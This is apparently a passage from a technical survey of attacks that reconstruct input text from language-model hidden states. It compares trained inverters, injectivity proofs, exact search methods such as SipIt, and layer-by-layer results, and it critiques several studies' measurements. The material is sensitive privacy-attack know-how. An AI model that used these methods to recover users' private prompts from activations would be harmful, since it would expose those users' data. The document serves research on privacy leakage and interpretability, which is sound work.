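For an 8-billion-parameter target, the best limit on training text length was 256 tokens, and a limit of 1,024 gave worse results. For prompts of around 1,000 tokens, Dong and colleagues report a token F1 of 81.6. Training for ten passes over the data instead of three raised F1 on the counselling prompts to 88.8 for Llama-3-8B, compared with about 97 for the best search attack that uses the model's weights. The extra training did little for the coding prompts.

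Counselling questions and general requests are both ordinary English prose, unlike code. Dong and colleagues show an example in which the prompt contains a database table and the inverter wrote a long string of unknown-token marks. They argue that an inverter can succeed only if its training data cover every token in the target text, and a few thousand texts can't cover a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. T5's vocabulary may have contributed to the failure, since an unknown-token mark normally stands for text that is missing from the vocabulary.

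Cosine similarity does not reflect most of this failure. With the 512-token limit, the original and reconstructed coding prompts had a similarity of 94 out of 100, although only about 60% of the tokens matched.

The trained inverter also makes different kinds of errors from a search. A search tends to replace some tokens with wrong ones, often from other languages, while the rest of the sentence stays legible. The trained inverter writes clean text but can drop whole sentences, especially from the middle or end of a prompt. Unlike the wrong tokens, these omissions aren't visible to a reader. Once trained, the inverter needs much less computation than the search because it only has to generate the text, while the search by default takes 50,000 optimisation steps for each text.

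### Embed Parrot

A year before that attack, Wan and colleagues had trained Embed Parrot, a transformer that takes all the hidden states of a text as input. It is trained to map them back to input embeddings, so that the simple lookups work again, rather than to write text directly. A linear layer converts the hidden states to the width of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and a second linear layer converts GPT-2 XL's output back to the target model's width. Training maximizes the cosine similarity between the converted output and the original input embeddings $h_1^0, \ldots, h_T^0$. The attacker then looks up the closest vocabulary entry for each position.

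Wan and colleagues trained a separate version of the inverter for each target model, using about 61,000 lines from a financial sentiment dataset. It raised token F1 from 26 to 66 at layer 30 of Llama-2-7B, and from 40 to 75 at layer 28 of ChatGLM-6B. Other pretrained models of similar size, including encoder-only and encoder-decoder ones, did worse than GPT-2 XL. Wan and colleagues also tried penalizing reconstructions to which a language model assigns low probability, but this usually didn't help.

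Predicting embeddings and then looking up the matching tokens has drawbacks. The attacker needs the target model's embedding matrix, which the auditor in the previous design doesn't have. The training objective also penalises near misses only lightly. Related words tend to have similar embeddings, so an output close to "boyfriend" scores well even if the right word is "friend", and the lookup then picks the wrong one. The loss that T5 minimises doesn't favour near misses in this way. Each GPT-2 XL output also depends only on the current and earlier vectors, so the output at "Lisbon" can't use those at "on" and "Friday".

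### A copy of the target model as the inverter

The largest design comes from *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, which tests how much of the input text a model's hidden states contain, because a system that answers questions about hidden states might just be reconstructing the text from them. The inverter is a copy of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its input includes the layer-15 hidden states of every token, which already have the right width because the two models are the same. The copy was fine-tuned with LoRA to write the original text, using 8.8 million web passages from MS MARCO, a dataset built for search and question answering. Training stopped after about one pass through the data because the inverter learned the task quickly.

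Their two single-vector inverters, one built on T5-base and one on Llama, had the same target model, layer and training passages, so the results show fairly directly what the other vectors are worth. The team then repeated everything with Mistral's Ministral-8B. The BLEU scores, out of 100, are for short phrases from a different dataset:

| Target model | Vectors given | Decoding model | BLEU | Training time (GPU-hours) |
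|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | Llama-3.1-8B | 95.46 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Last only | T5-base | 13.34 | 192 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Last only | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.47 | 192 |
| Ministral-8B | All | Ministral-8B | 95.88 | 96 |
| Ministral-8B | Last only | T5-base | 4.38 | 192 |
| Ministral-8B | Last only | Ministral-8B | 3.49 | 192 |

The single-vector inverters took twice as long to train and still recovered very little. One test phrase was "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005." T5 produced "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005" from the last vector, and Llama produced text about the team moving to its new stadium at Toyota Center in 2007. Both evidently recovered a sports team, a new stadium and a rough date. Given all the vectors, Llama reproduced the phrase exactly except for a capital letter at the start. In another phrase it added "this" before the first word. Web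 passages usually begin with a complete sentence, so both errors may come from what the inverter learned about how texts start.

The researchers suggest that T5 may have beaten Llama on single vectors because it has an encoder. But the vec2text code gives T5 16 input vectors by default, while Llama received only one, and the number of input vectors also affected scores in *Rep2Text*. The T5 inverter had not converged when training stopped, so its scores might have gone higher.

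The table below sets the five designs side by side.

| Design | Input | Training data | Cost | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest embedding | One vector at a time, and the target's embedding matrix | None | A comparison with every vocabulary entry for each token | One token per vector |
| Classifier | One vector at a time | Texts the attacker submits to the target | Training a classifier, with no language model | One token per vector |
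| T5 with projection module | All vectors together | Instruction-2M for short texts, 9,485 texts for long ones | Training T5-base for 1 to 10 passes over the data | Free text, sometimes with sentences missing |
| Embed Parrot | Each vector with those before it, and the target's embedding matrix | About 61,000 lines of financial text | Training with a model of 1.5 billion parameters | One embedding per vector, then the nearest token |
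| Copy of the target model | All vectors together | 8.8 million web passages | 96 GPU-hours with LoRA | Free text, almost verbatim on short phrases |

Nobody has tested all five on the same texts and layers, so it isn't clear how much the largest one improves on a classifier. The gain is probably small for early layers, because a classifier already recovers more than 90% there.

### Why the full row is so much easier to invert

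A single vector is large enough to hold a short text, so its size can't explain why Llama scored only 6.47 on phrases like the Pizza Hut Park one. Choosing one token out of 128,000 takes 17 bits, so that phrase, with about a dozen tokens, needs about 200 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16-bit precision has 65,536 bits.

The difference comes from what each of the target model's vectors needs to carry. The vector at "Friday" doesn't need to carry "Lisbon", because the model can attend again to the vector at "Lisbon". This also makes it useful for the model to keep each token readable at its own position, since later layers would have trouble retrieving "Lisbon" if an earlier layer erased it there. An all-position inverter reads each token from the position where the model is most likely to have kept it.

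The inverter's task is also simpler to learn when it has one vector per token. It has to learn how the model represents each token in context, and it can apply this to a text of any length. An inverter that reads only the last vector has to separate many tokens that the model has mixed together and work out their order.

Inverters that read every token's hidden state also get more training examples from each text. The 9,485 NoRobots texts, cut at 256 tokens, contain up to 2.4 million vectors, each with a known token. A single-vector inverter that used only the last token of each text would get 9,485 examples.

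The pressure to keep each token readable should weaken towards the end of the model, because fewer attention steps remain that can use it. After the last layer, no other position uses the vector at "Lisbon".

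## What proofs, exact search and control experiments say about trained inverters

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, two inverters received the same last-token vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, but one had twice the BLEU score of the other. The difference must therefore come from the inverters. A low score can mean that the vector lacks information about the input text, that the inverter fails to recover it, or both.

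### What the loss proves

Let $X$ be a text drawn at random from some collection and $h$ its hidden state. The entropy $H(X)$ is the average number of bits it takes to specify the text. $H(X \mid h)$ is the average number it still takes for someone who knows $h$. The difference is the information that $h$ carries about the text:

$$I(X;h) = H(X) - H(X \mid h)$$

An inverter assigns a probability $q(x \mid h)$ to every text $x$. If $p(x \mid h)$ is the true probability, the inverter's average cross-entropy loss, summed over the tokens of a text, is

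$$L = \mathbb{E}[-\log q(X \mid h)] = H(X \mid h) + \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid h))\big]$$

The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the inverter's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. So $L \ge H(X \mid h)$, and

$$I(X;h) \ge H(X) - L$$

Suppose we know everything in "Anna flew to Lisbon on Friday" except the city, which is one of four equally likely ones. Then $H(X)$ is 2 bits. If an inverter has an average loss of 0.5 bits, the vector carries at least 1.5 bits about the city. If the loss is 2 bits, the bound is zero. A poor inverter can't show that information is absent, though, because the vector may hold the city in a form that the inverter hasn't learned to decode.

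The bound requires measuring $L$ on texts the inverter did not train on, since memorised texts would make $L$ too low. It also requires $H(X)$, which nobody knows exactly for natural language. A researcher can substitute the loss of a model that predicts the same texts without the hidden state, but an imperfect model's loss is higher than $H(X)$, so the result can overstate the information in the hidden state.

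### Distinct texts, distinct vectors

For exact vectors, theory gives an answer that no inverter could. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a decoder-only transformer almost surely gives every text its own last-token vector. If $r(s;\theta)$ is this vector for text $s$ in a model with parameters $\theta$, the theorem is that, with probability one over the random initial parameters,

$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

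The proof fixes two texts and looks at the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the parameters:

$$f(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

The two texts collide at any parameter setting where $f$ is zero. Every component of the model is real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals a power series, so $f$ is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve on a sheet of paper, which a randomly chosen point almost surely misses. A single parameter setting that separates the two texts rules out the first case. If the texts differ at an early position, for example, an attention head can be set so that the last position attends almost entirely to that early position and copies information about its token.

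Random initialisation therefore avoids the collisions, and training doesn't introduce them, because a gradient-descent step can stretch and bend a region of parameter space but almost never flattens it onto a thin set. The limited context length allows only finitely many pairs of texts, so the result holds for all of them at once.

The theorem assumes real-number arithmetic, initial parameters drawn from a continuous distribution, gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1, and smooth activation functions. All 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed meet the last condition, but models that use the older ReLU function don't, because it has a kink at zero. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to optimisers such as Adam, but excludes gradient clipping and low-precision updates, both common in practice. Collisions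 are also easy to create deliberately by giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding, since swapping one for the other then leaves every hidden state unchanged.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained models. They took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, other web pages and code, and compared every pair of last-token vectors, about five billion pairs. No pair came within $10^{-6}$, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. In two smaller models, they also appended every vocabulary token to each of the ten texts with the closest vectors, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. These tests covered only a tiny fraction of all possible texts.

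Another test used 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each followed by a request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" whatever the passage says, so the model doesn't need the passage to predict it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last-token vectors for any two passages still differed by at least 0.046 after the first layer and 6.2 after the last.

### Exact search with SipIt

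SipIt, a search method by Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers a text one token at a time, from first to last, using the vectors at all positions. It needs the target model's weights only up to the observed layer, and accepts a token if the resulting vector matches the observed one to within a small tolerance. To choose which tokens to try first, it adjusts a continuous embedding by gradient descent to move the resulting hidden state towards the observed one, then tries the tokens with the nearest embeddings. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test texts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried tokens in random order. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, it recovered all 50 texts of 10 tokens and tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary. It also recovered strings of 100 random tokens, which no language model could guess,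 and did so faster than it recovered ordinary text.

### Why distinct vectors can still be unreadable

If every text has its own vector, $H(X \mid h)$ is zero and the vector carries all the information in the text. An inverter's loss then comes entirely from the inverter's shortcomings. Nikolaou and colleagues likewise conclude that missing information is not the reason an inversion method fails.

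The theorem guarantees only that some function maps each vector back to its text. That function could be a lookup table of every possible text, which no network could store. A trained inverter has to learn a rule from perhaps several hundred thousand examples that also works on vectors it has never seen. A cipher likewise gives different messages different ciphertexts, yet someone without the key can't read them. Słowikowski and Majewski write that, in the all-position case, recovery has a single correct answer and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) counts a model as invertible only if someone can find a working inversion function in practice.

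SipIt does not need to learn the inverse function because it checks each guess against the target model. An inverter that decodes the vector in one pass must produce different texts even for vectors that differ very slightly.

Small differences are also the first to disappear under noise. Suppose that SipIt has already recovered the tokens $\pi$ before position $t$, and let

$$\Delta_{\pi,t} = \min_{v \neq v'} \lVert h_t(\pi, v) - h_t(\pi, v')\rVert$$

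be the smallest distance between the vectors that any two candidate tokens $v$ and $v'$ would produce there. SipIt is certain to find the right token if the noise in the observed vector is smaller than $\Delta_{\pi,t}/2$. Beyond that, the noisy vector may be closer to the wrong candidate's vector than to the right one's. Then $H(X \mid h)$ can be above zero for the noisy vector, and information really is lost. Some defences add noise for this reason.

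Rounding has a similar effect. In tests on Llama-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none with 4-bit rounding, but they rounded the model's weights. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model whose hidden states can still vary finely, whereas rounding the hidden states gives many nearby vectors the same values.

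Text length may matter too. For the hardest pairs of texts, von Strauss found that the distance between vectors, divided by the number of positions where the texts differ, shrinks as texts get longer.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the injectivity proof from hidden states to next-token probabilities, and notes that the same caveat about finite precision applies.

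### Fluent guesses

The opposite mistake is to credit the vector with something the inverter guessed. By Bayes' rule, which Dong and colleagues applied to inverters, $p(x \mid h)$ is proportional to $p(h \mid x)\,p(x)$, the evidence from the vector times the prior. Suppose the original is "Anna flew to Lisbon on Friday", but in the inverter's training texts people fly to London four times as often as to Lisbon. If the evidence the inverter extracts from the vector favours Lisbon by three to one, the combined odds for Lisbon are three to four, and the inverter writes "London". At ten to one, it writes "Lisbon". Both sentences are equally fluent, so a reader can't tell from the text whether the vector or the prior determined the city.

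In one example from *Rep2Text*, the original text begins "List of submissions to the 37th Academy Awards for Best Foreign Language Film", but the inverter's reconstruction refers to the 80th. The inverter evidently recovered the topic from the vector but seems to have guessed a plausible number.

To measure the role of guessing, Zhao and colleagues trained the *Rep2Text* inverter three times on 16-token passages, with Mistral-7B as the target model and Llama-3.2-3B as the decoding model. The first run used true pairs of vectors and texts. In the second, the inverter had to write each text with its words in reverse order, as in "Friday on Lisbon to flew Anna". The third paired each vector with an unrelated text.

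| Training pairs | ROUGE-L | Token F1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs | 0.474 | 0.477 | 0.782 |
| Words in reverse order | 0.410 | 0.423 | 0.738 |
| Random pairs | 0.076 | 0.091 | 0.396 |

With random pairs, the vector contains nothing about the text the inverter has to write, so these scores show how well an inverter does by guessing, which here is a BERTScore of roughly 0.396. The reversed texts are a useful check because they are hard for a language model to predict. Scores on them fell only slightly, so much of the recovery must come from the vector.

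The training losses give a rough estimate of how much information the hidden states carry about the text. The average loss per token was 1.329 nats with true pairs and 3.078 nats with random pairs. If we take the second figure as an estimate of the text's entropy $H(X)$ per token, the difference is 1.749 nats, or about 2.5 bits. Over 16 tokens, that makes about 40 of an estimated 71 bits. This isn't a strict lower bound, because these are training losses, label smoothing affects them, and 3.078 probably overestimates the entropy.

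The random-pair score also understates how much guessing contributes to a good reconstruction, because it measures only what the decoding model can guess with no clue about the text. Once an inverter has recovered "Academy Awards for Best Foreign" from a vector, the decoding model can guess "Language Film" from those words alone, and the random-pair score doesn't capture this.

### Answering questions from reconstructed text

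Correct answers about a hidden state can be misleading in the same way. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tested Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which fine-tunes a language model to answer questions directly from the hidden states of all of a text's tokens. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For comparison, an inverter reconstructed the text from layer-15 hidden states, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the question from the reconstruction alone. The table gives the share of correct answers, with LIT's averaged over layers 1 to 15.

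| Question about | LIT | Original text | Text rebuilt from all vectors | Text rebuilt from the last vector (T5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Food of a country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Position of an athlete | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Maker of a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

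The reconstructed text did at least as well as LIT on four of the six kinds of question and worse on the two about athletes. It also did almost exactly as well as the original text, so the all-position inverter lost almost none of the information these questions needed. The answering model used its general knowledge to answer. For example, if the reconstruction named a country, the model could recall its currency. LIT may have been doing the same thing internally, so its correct answers don't prove that it read anything from the hidden states beyond the input text.

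Even a poor reconstruction can be useful. The inverter in the last column reproduced little of the original wording, but its output led to the right currency 44% of the time.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people. When the people's attributes fitted what their names suggested, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people before fine-tuning, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers then matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, which suggests that it was guessing from the names.

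## Layer-by-layer comparisons

Published comparisons differ on which layer allows the most text to be recovered. For inverters that read only the last token's vector, one study found that the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B was near the middle, and another found that it was at the very end. Searches that use every token's vector worked best on layers near the start.

### What depth can change

Each layer computes its whole row of vectors from the row below it and from nothing else. A basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

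$$I(X; H^{l+1}) \le I(X; H^l)$$

for a text $X$ and the row $H^l$ after layer $l$. No layer can add information about the text to the row as a whole.

The last token's vector can carry information about earlier tokens, because each layer also draws on the vectors to its left. Before the first layer, it reflects only its own token, so recovery of the input text from it should improve over the first layers. Recovery may worsen again in later layers if other content replaces information about the early words.

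Von Strauss showed that, in exact arithmetic, the last token's vector after any layer almost surely determines the whole text. But the text may be easier or harder for an inverter or a search to recover at different depths, and the layer sweeps measure this.

### Six layers of Llama-3.1-8B in *Rep2Text*

Zhao and colleagues trained a separate *Rep2Text* adapter for each of six layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The input texts were 16-token Wikipedia passages, and a frozen copy of the same model generated the reconstructions. The last three columns are ratings by GPT-4.1-mini.

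| Layer | ROUGE-1 | Structure | Entities | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 15 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

Word overlap is highest at layers 10 and 15, the sentence structure score at layer 10, and the entity score at layer 15. The topic score stays flat from layer 10 to layer 20. Zhao and colleagues suggest that details about entities may need deeper processing than sentence structure does. However, the entity peak is a difference of only 0.01. Entity scores vary between texts with a standard deviation of about 0.23, so with 1,000 test passages each average is uncertain by roughly 0.007. The later declines are much larger. From layer 10 to layer 30, the structure score falls by 0.13 and ROUGE-1 by 0.08, though the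 topic score falls by only 0.03.

They repeated the sweep on three other target models, again with Llama-3.1-8B as the decoding model. For Mistral-7B, ROUGE-1 also peaked in the middle layers, with 0.55 at layer 15 and 0.47 at layer 30. For Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, it was 0.45 or 0.46 from layer 4 to layer 13, then fell to 0.38 at layer 26.

Gemma-7B showed the opposite trend. Its ROUGE-1 was 0.45 at layer 4, 0.53 at layer 13, 0.50 at layer 18 and 0.64 at layer 26. Layer 26 was the deepest of its 28 layers tested, so the true peak may be later. Even there, its entity score was 0.64, lower than any of the other three models scored at any layer. Words are evidently easy to recover from Gemma's late vectors, but it is not especially easy to recover who or what a passage is about.

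Zhao and colleagues conclude that the best layer depends on the model's architecture. But the four models also differ in their training data and tokenizers, so the sweep can't show that architecture is the reason the best layer varies.

### Later layers do better in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao and colleagues tested layers 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 and 31 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and six layers from 4 to 39 of Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. They count layers from zero, so layer 31 is Llama's last. At each layer they trained one inverter that decoded with the target model and another that decoded with the much smaller Qwen3-4B. They scored both inverters before and after one round of DPO by how well a language model could answer questions from the reconstructions.

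Averaged over six sources of text, the scores generally rose with depth in both target models, whichever model did the decoding. The earliest layers were much the hardest to invert. The sources behaved differently, however:

- News and scientific texts improved fairly steadily towards the last layers, especially on questions about details.
- Emotional sentences and tweets reached strong scores by the middle layers and then levelled off.
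- Chat requests gained little from the deepest layers.
- Wikipedia had low gist scores at every layer, and its detail scores improved little in the late layers.

Depth helped least on Wikipedia, the only kind of text that both studies used. This result bears directly on the disagreement because *Rep2Text* tested its layers only on Wikipedia.

After DPO, the Llama inverter's detail score on Wikipedia dropped at layer 31, mostly because of repetitive outputs. In the other outputs, the inverter recovered about as many of the original names and numbers as before but included more wrong ones. DPO changes the inverter but not the hidden states, so the drop can't mean that layer 31 holds less information about Wikipedia texts.

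The same study also shows that the best layer depends on the method. Zhao and colleagues trained two other methods on the same hidden states to answer the same questions directly. Activation oracles normalise the hidden state and add it to a vector early in a fine-tuned copy of the target model. LatentQA, a form of Latent Interpretation Tuning, replaces that vector with the raw hidden state. Both did best at layer 27 of Llama. Activation oracles got worse at layer 31, but LatentQA's scores held steady or kept improving towards the last layers. On Mistral, activation oracles did best at layer 19 and LatentQA at layer 39. A peak in the middle of one method's curve therefore doesn't prove that the middle layers hold the most information.

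### Searching with every token's vector

Dong and colleagues tried to recover input text from Llama-2-7B by searching for text whose hidden states matched those of every input token. Recovery mostly got harder at deeper layers. They built one search for early layers and another for late layers after an older method, which gives every vocabulary entry an adjustable weight at every position, recovered none of the tokens even at layer 2.

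Their method for early layers, Embedding Recovery, closely resembles the search by Fan and colleagues, which adjusts input embeddings until the hidden states match and then looks up the nearest tokens. Embedding Recovery starts from embeddings of zeros and measures the squared distance between hidden states. An optional penalty keeps the embeddings similar to real ones, since they otherwise tend to grow too large.

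The adjustment needs the gradient of the distance $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the input embeddings $W$, which the chain rule gives as a product over layers:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial H^l}\, J_l\, J_{l-1} \cdots J_1$$

Here $J_k$ holds the partial derivatives of layer $k$'s outputs with respect to its inputs. If every layer enlarges the gradient, its size grows exponentially with depth. Dong and colleagues measured gradients of around $10^{12}$ at layer 8, equivalent to each of the eight layers multiplying a gradient of size 1 by about 32. They attribute the search's poor solutions to these gradients. At layer 16, Embedding Recovery had a token F1 of 7.56 out of 100 on a sample of 200 texts.

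Token Basis Selection, their method for deep layers, describes each embedding by its coordinates along a set of 4,096 perpendicular directions. It gets the directions from a singular value decomposition, which factors the model's embedding matrix. If $B$ is the matrix of directions and $z$ the list of coordinates, the candidate embedding is

$$w = \frac{5}{\pi}\arctan(zB)$$

and the search adjusts $z$. The arctangent keeps every number in $w$ between −2.5 and 2.5. With this change, gradients at deep layers stayed about as small as at shallow ones. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the small numbers in $B$. But switching to perpendicular coordinates doesn't change a gradient's length, so the limit on $w$ probably matters more. The two searches also start from different points, which may contribute.

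On 479 instructions of up to 63 tokens, the scores out of 100 were:

| Layer | Search | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding Recovery | 88.2 | 52.6 |
| 8 | Embedding Recovery | 87.9 | 6.1 |
| 8 | Token Basis Selection | 82.6 | 48.2 |
| 16 | Token Basis Selection | 69.1 | 31.7 |
| 24 | Token Basis Selection | 75.3 | 27.4 |
| 32 | Token Basis Selection | 56.0 | 4.0 |

Even from the last layer, the search recovered about 19 of the 479 instructions without an error.

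These scores measure how hard the search is at each layer, not how much information the layer holds. Token F1 rises from layer 16 to layer 24, but the hidden states at layer 24 are computed entirely from those at layer 16, so they can't contain extra information. Dong and colleagues found more stray tokens from languages such as Russian and Korean in the layer-16 reconstructions. The search at layer 16 stopped improving after 20,000 steps, while the search at layer 24 kept improving until 30,000. Lowering the learning rate at layer 16 didn't help, and they leave the cause to future work.

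A different search method can also do much better on the same hidden states. Fan and colleagues tested Token Basis Selection and their own method on hidden states from the fifth layer of Qwen3-8B. The average of precision and recall was 88.3 out of 100 for Token Basis Selection and 99.5 for their method. Their method adjusts the embeddings directly, as Embedding Recovery does, but it starts from the embeddings of random real tokens and compares hidden states by cosine distance.

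They also varied the layer, but only from 2 to 7 and on the small Qwen3-0.6B. Because their search was so accurate on intact vectors, they first set the smaller half of the numbers in each hidden state to zero. On general questions, precision then fell from 99.8 at layer 2 to 77.7 at layer 7, and recall fell from 98.9 to 69.8. At layer 5, precision was 92.9 on the damaged vectors and 99.8 on intact ones. The sweep therefore measures how accurate the search is on damaged vectors at each layer, and the decline on intact vectors may be much smaller.

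Fan and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline: each layer discards some information, and the search gets harder as the phone's part of the model grows. Searches can't separate the two, but trained classifiers provide some evidence. Luo and colleagues' classifiers also recovered more from early layers than from late ones, and exploding gradients can't explain that decline because a classifier never sends gradients through the target model. So each token probably becomes harder to read from its own vector as depth increases. Even so, Wan and colleagues' Embed Parrot recovered much of the text near the end of Llama-2-7B.

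### Measuring a layer's resistance to inversion

Fan and colleagues also tried to measure how strongly each part of a layer resists inversion. Suppose a component turns an input $z$ into an output $y$, and an attacker matches $y$ only up to a small error $\delta$. The attacker's estimate of the input will then be off by some amount $\Delta$. If $J$ is the component's matrix of partial derivatives, $\delta$ is approximately $\Delta J$. Their measure, the Perturbation Amplification Factor (PAF), is

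$$\mathrm{PAF} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)} \sum_i \left|\frac{\lVert J\rVert_2 \cos\theta_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i + 1}}\right|$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the eigenvalues of $JJ^\top$ and $\theta_i$ is the angle between the error, carried back through $J$, and the $i$-th eigenvector. They interpret a high value as resistance to inversion, because a small error in the output would then mean a large error in the input.

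Fan and colleagues computed PAF for the components of the first five layers in four models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. In Falcon3-1B, values ranged from 0.116 to 5.281. PAF for the same kind of component could differ greatly between models. The normalisation step in the first layer had a PAF of 7.501 in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.328 in Falcon3-1B. Within a model, values were fairly stable from layer to layer after the first. Activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside the feed-forward network, scored low in every model. They conclude that these steps make inversion easier.

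The formula doesn't seem to support that reading. Take a component that multiplies a single number by $a$. An output error of $\delta$ means an input error of $\delta/a$, so $a = 0.1$ multiplies errors by 10 and $a = 10$ divides them by 10. PAF reduces to $a/\sqrt{a^2+1}$, which is about 0.1 in the first case and 0.995 in the second, so the component that is harder to invert gets the lower score. An activation function that flattens its input would get a low PAF for the same reason.

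To test their explanation, they removed each component in turn, reran their search on the altered model, and compared the ROUGE-L score with the PAF of the removed component. If high-PAF components resist inversion, removing them should help the attacker, so the correlation should be positive. The four reported correlations range from −0.59 to −0.81. They present this as confirmation, but the sign contradicts their prediction, unless the minus signs are a misprint. PAF also leaves out the residual connections, which carry each vector past the component unchanged. It covers only the first five layers, so it can't explain what happens in the middle or at the end of a large model.

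### Why the last-token studies disagree

The searches used all the vectors, while the two studies by Zhao and colleagues inverted only the last token's vector. This difference can't explain why those two studies disagree with each other. Both also used a version of Llama-3.1-8B.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. In *Rep2Text*, recovery of wording declined after layer 15 while recovery of topic barely changed, and questions about gist depend more on topic than on wording. Testing with question answering might therefore have flattened the *Rep2Text* curve, but it probably wouldn't have made it rise.

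Differences between the texts may explain more of the discrepancy. The *Rep2Text* passages are 16 tokens long and can stop in mid-sentence. The texts in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* run to 64 tokens, and those from Wikipedia and scientific articles keep only complete sentences. The model may need more layers to bring information from a longer text to its last token. Where the text ends may also matter, because a vector in the middle of a phrase helps predict the next word, while one at the end of a sentence helps predict how the next sentence begins, which depends more on the subject. Late layers might therefore keep more of the gist of a complete text. *Rep2Text* varied text length only at layer 10, so it does not show whether the best layer shifts with length.

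Instruction tuning is a less likely explanation. *Rep2Text* used the base version of Llama and the later study used the Instruct version, but Gemma-7B is also a base model, and its recovery was best near the last layer. Dong and colleagues also found that fine-tuned versions of a model usually have hidden states close to the original's. Nobody has run the same layer-by-layer comparison on a base model and its Instruct version.

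Activation oracles and LatentQA show that the inverter's design can change which layer is best, and the inverters in *Rep2Text* and the later study differ in several ways. *Rep2Text* trains only the adapter and uses the same learning rate for every layer, while the later study also adjusts the decoding model with LoRA. In the *Rep2Text* adapter, a hidden state with a larger norm leaves less room for the learned pieces, while the later adapter's normalisation removes most of the norm's effect. If the norm grows with depth, as a running sum's easily can, the *Rep2Text* adapter would be at a disadvantage in late layers.

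An experiment could separate these causes by training both inverters on Wikipedia passages of 16 and 64 tokens, with hidden states from layers 10, 20 and 30 of the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, for a total of 24 training runs. Scoring every output by both ROUGE-1 and question answering would show how much the choice of measure affects the results, without any further training. The two studies report about 14 GPU-hours for a *Rep2Text* adapter and 12 for the other inverter before DPO, so the runs would take roughly 300 GPU-hours, or somewhat more because of the longer texts. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* used about 2,900 in total.

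When the vectors of all tokens are available, comparing the accuracy of a classifier and a search on the same texts at every layer is useful. If the search's accuracy falls much faster than the classifier's, the difference comes from the difficulty of searching. If both fall together, the tokens are becoming harder to recover from the vectors.

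## Tests with longer and shorter texts

At 17 bits per token, a 16-token text needs at most about 272 of the 65,536 bits in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) turn this count into an upper bound on the number of tokens $L$ that one vector can specify:

$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the vector, $b$ is the number of bits per entry, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The bound is about 3,860 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, and it is higher for ordinary English because a language model can predict much of the text without the vector.

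Inverters make mistakes on texts of 8 tokens, about 0.2% of that bound. The size of the vector is therefore not what stops them.

### One hidden state, 8 to 256 tokens

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of text length by training a separate *Rep2Text* adapter for each length. Each adapter took last-token vectors from layer 10 on Wikipedia passages and gave the decoding model as many input vectors as the passage had tokens. Llama-3.1-8B was both the target and the decoding model for passages of up to 64 tokens, and Llama-3.2-3B was both for longer ones. They also ran the smaller model at 16 tokens to link the two sets of results.

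| Model and text length | Topic | Entities | Structure | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 8 tokens | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 8B, 16 tokens | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
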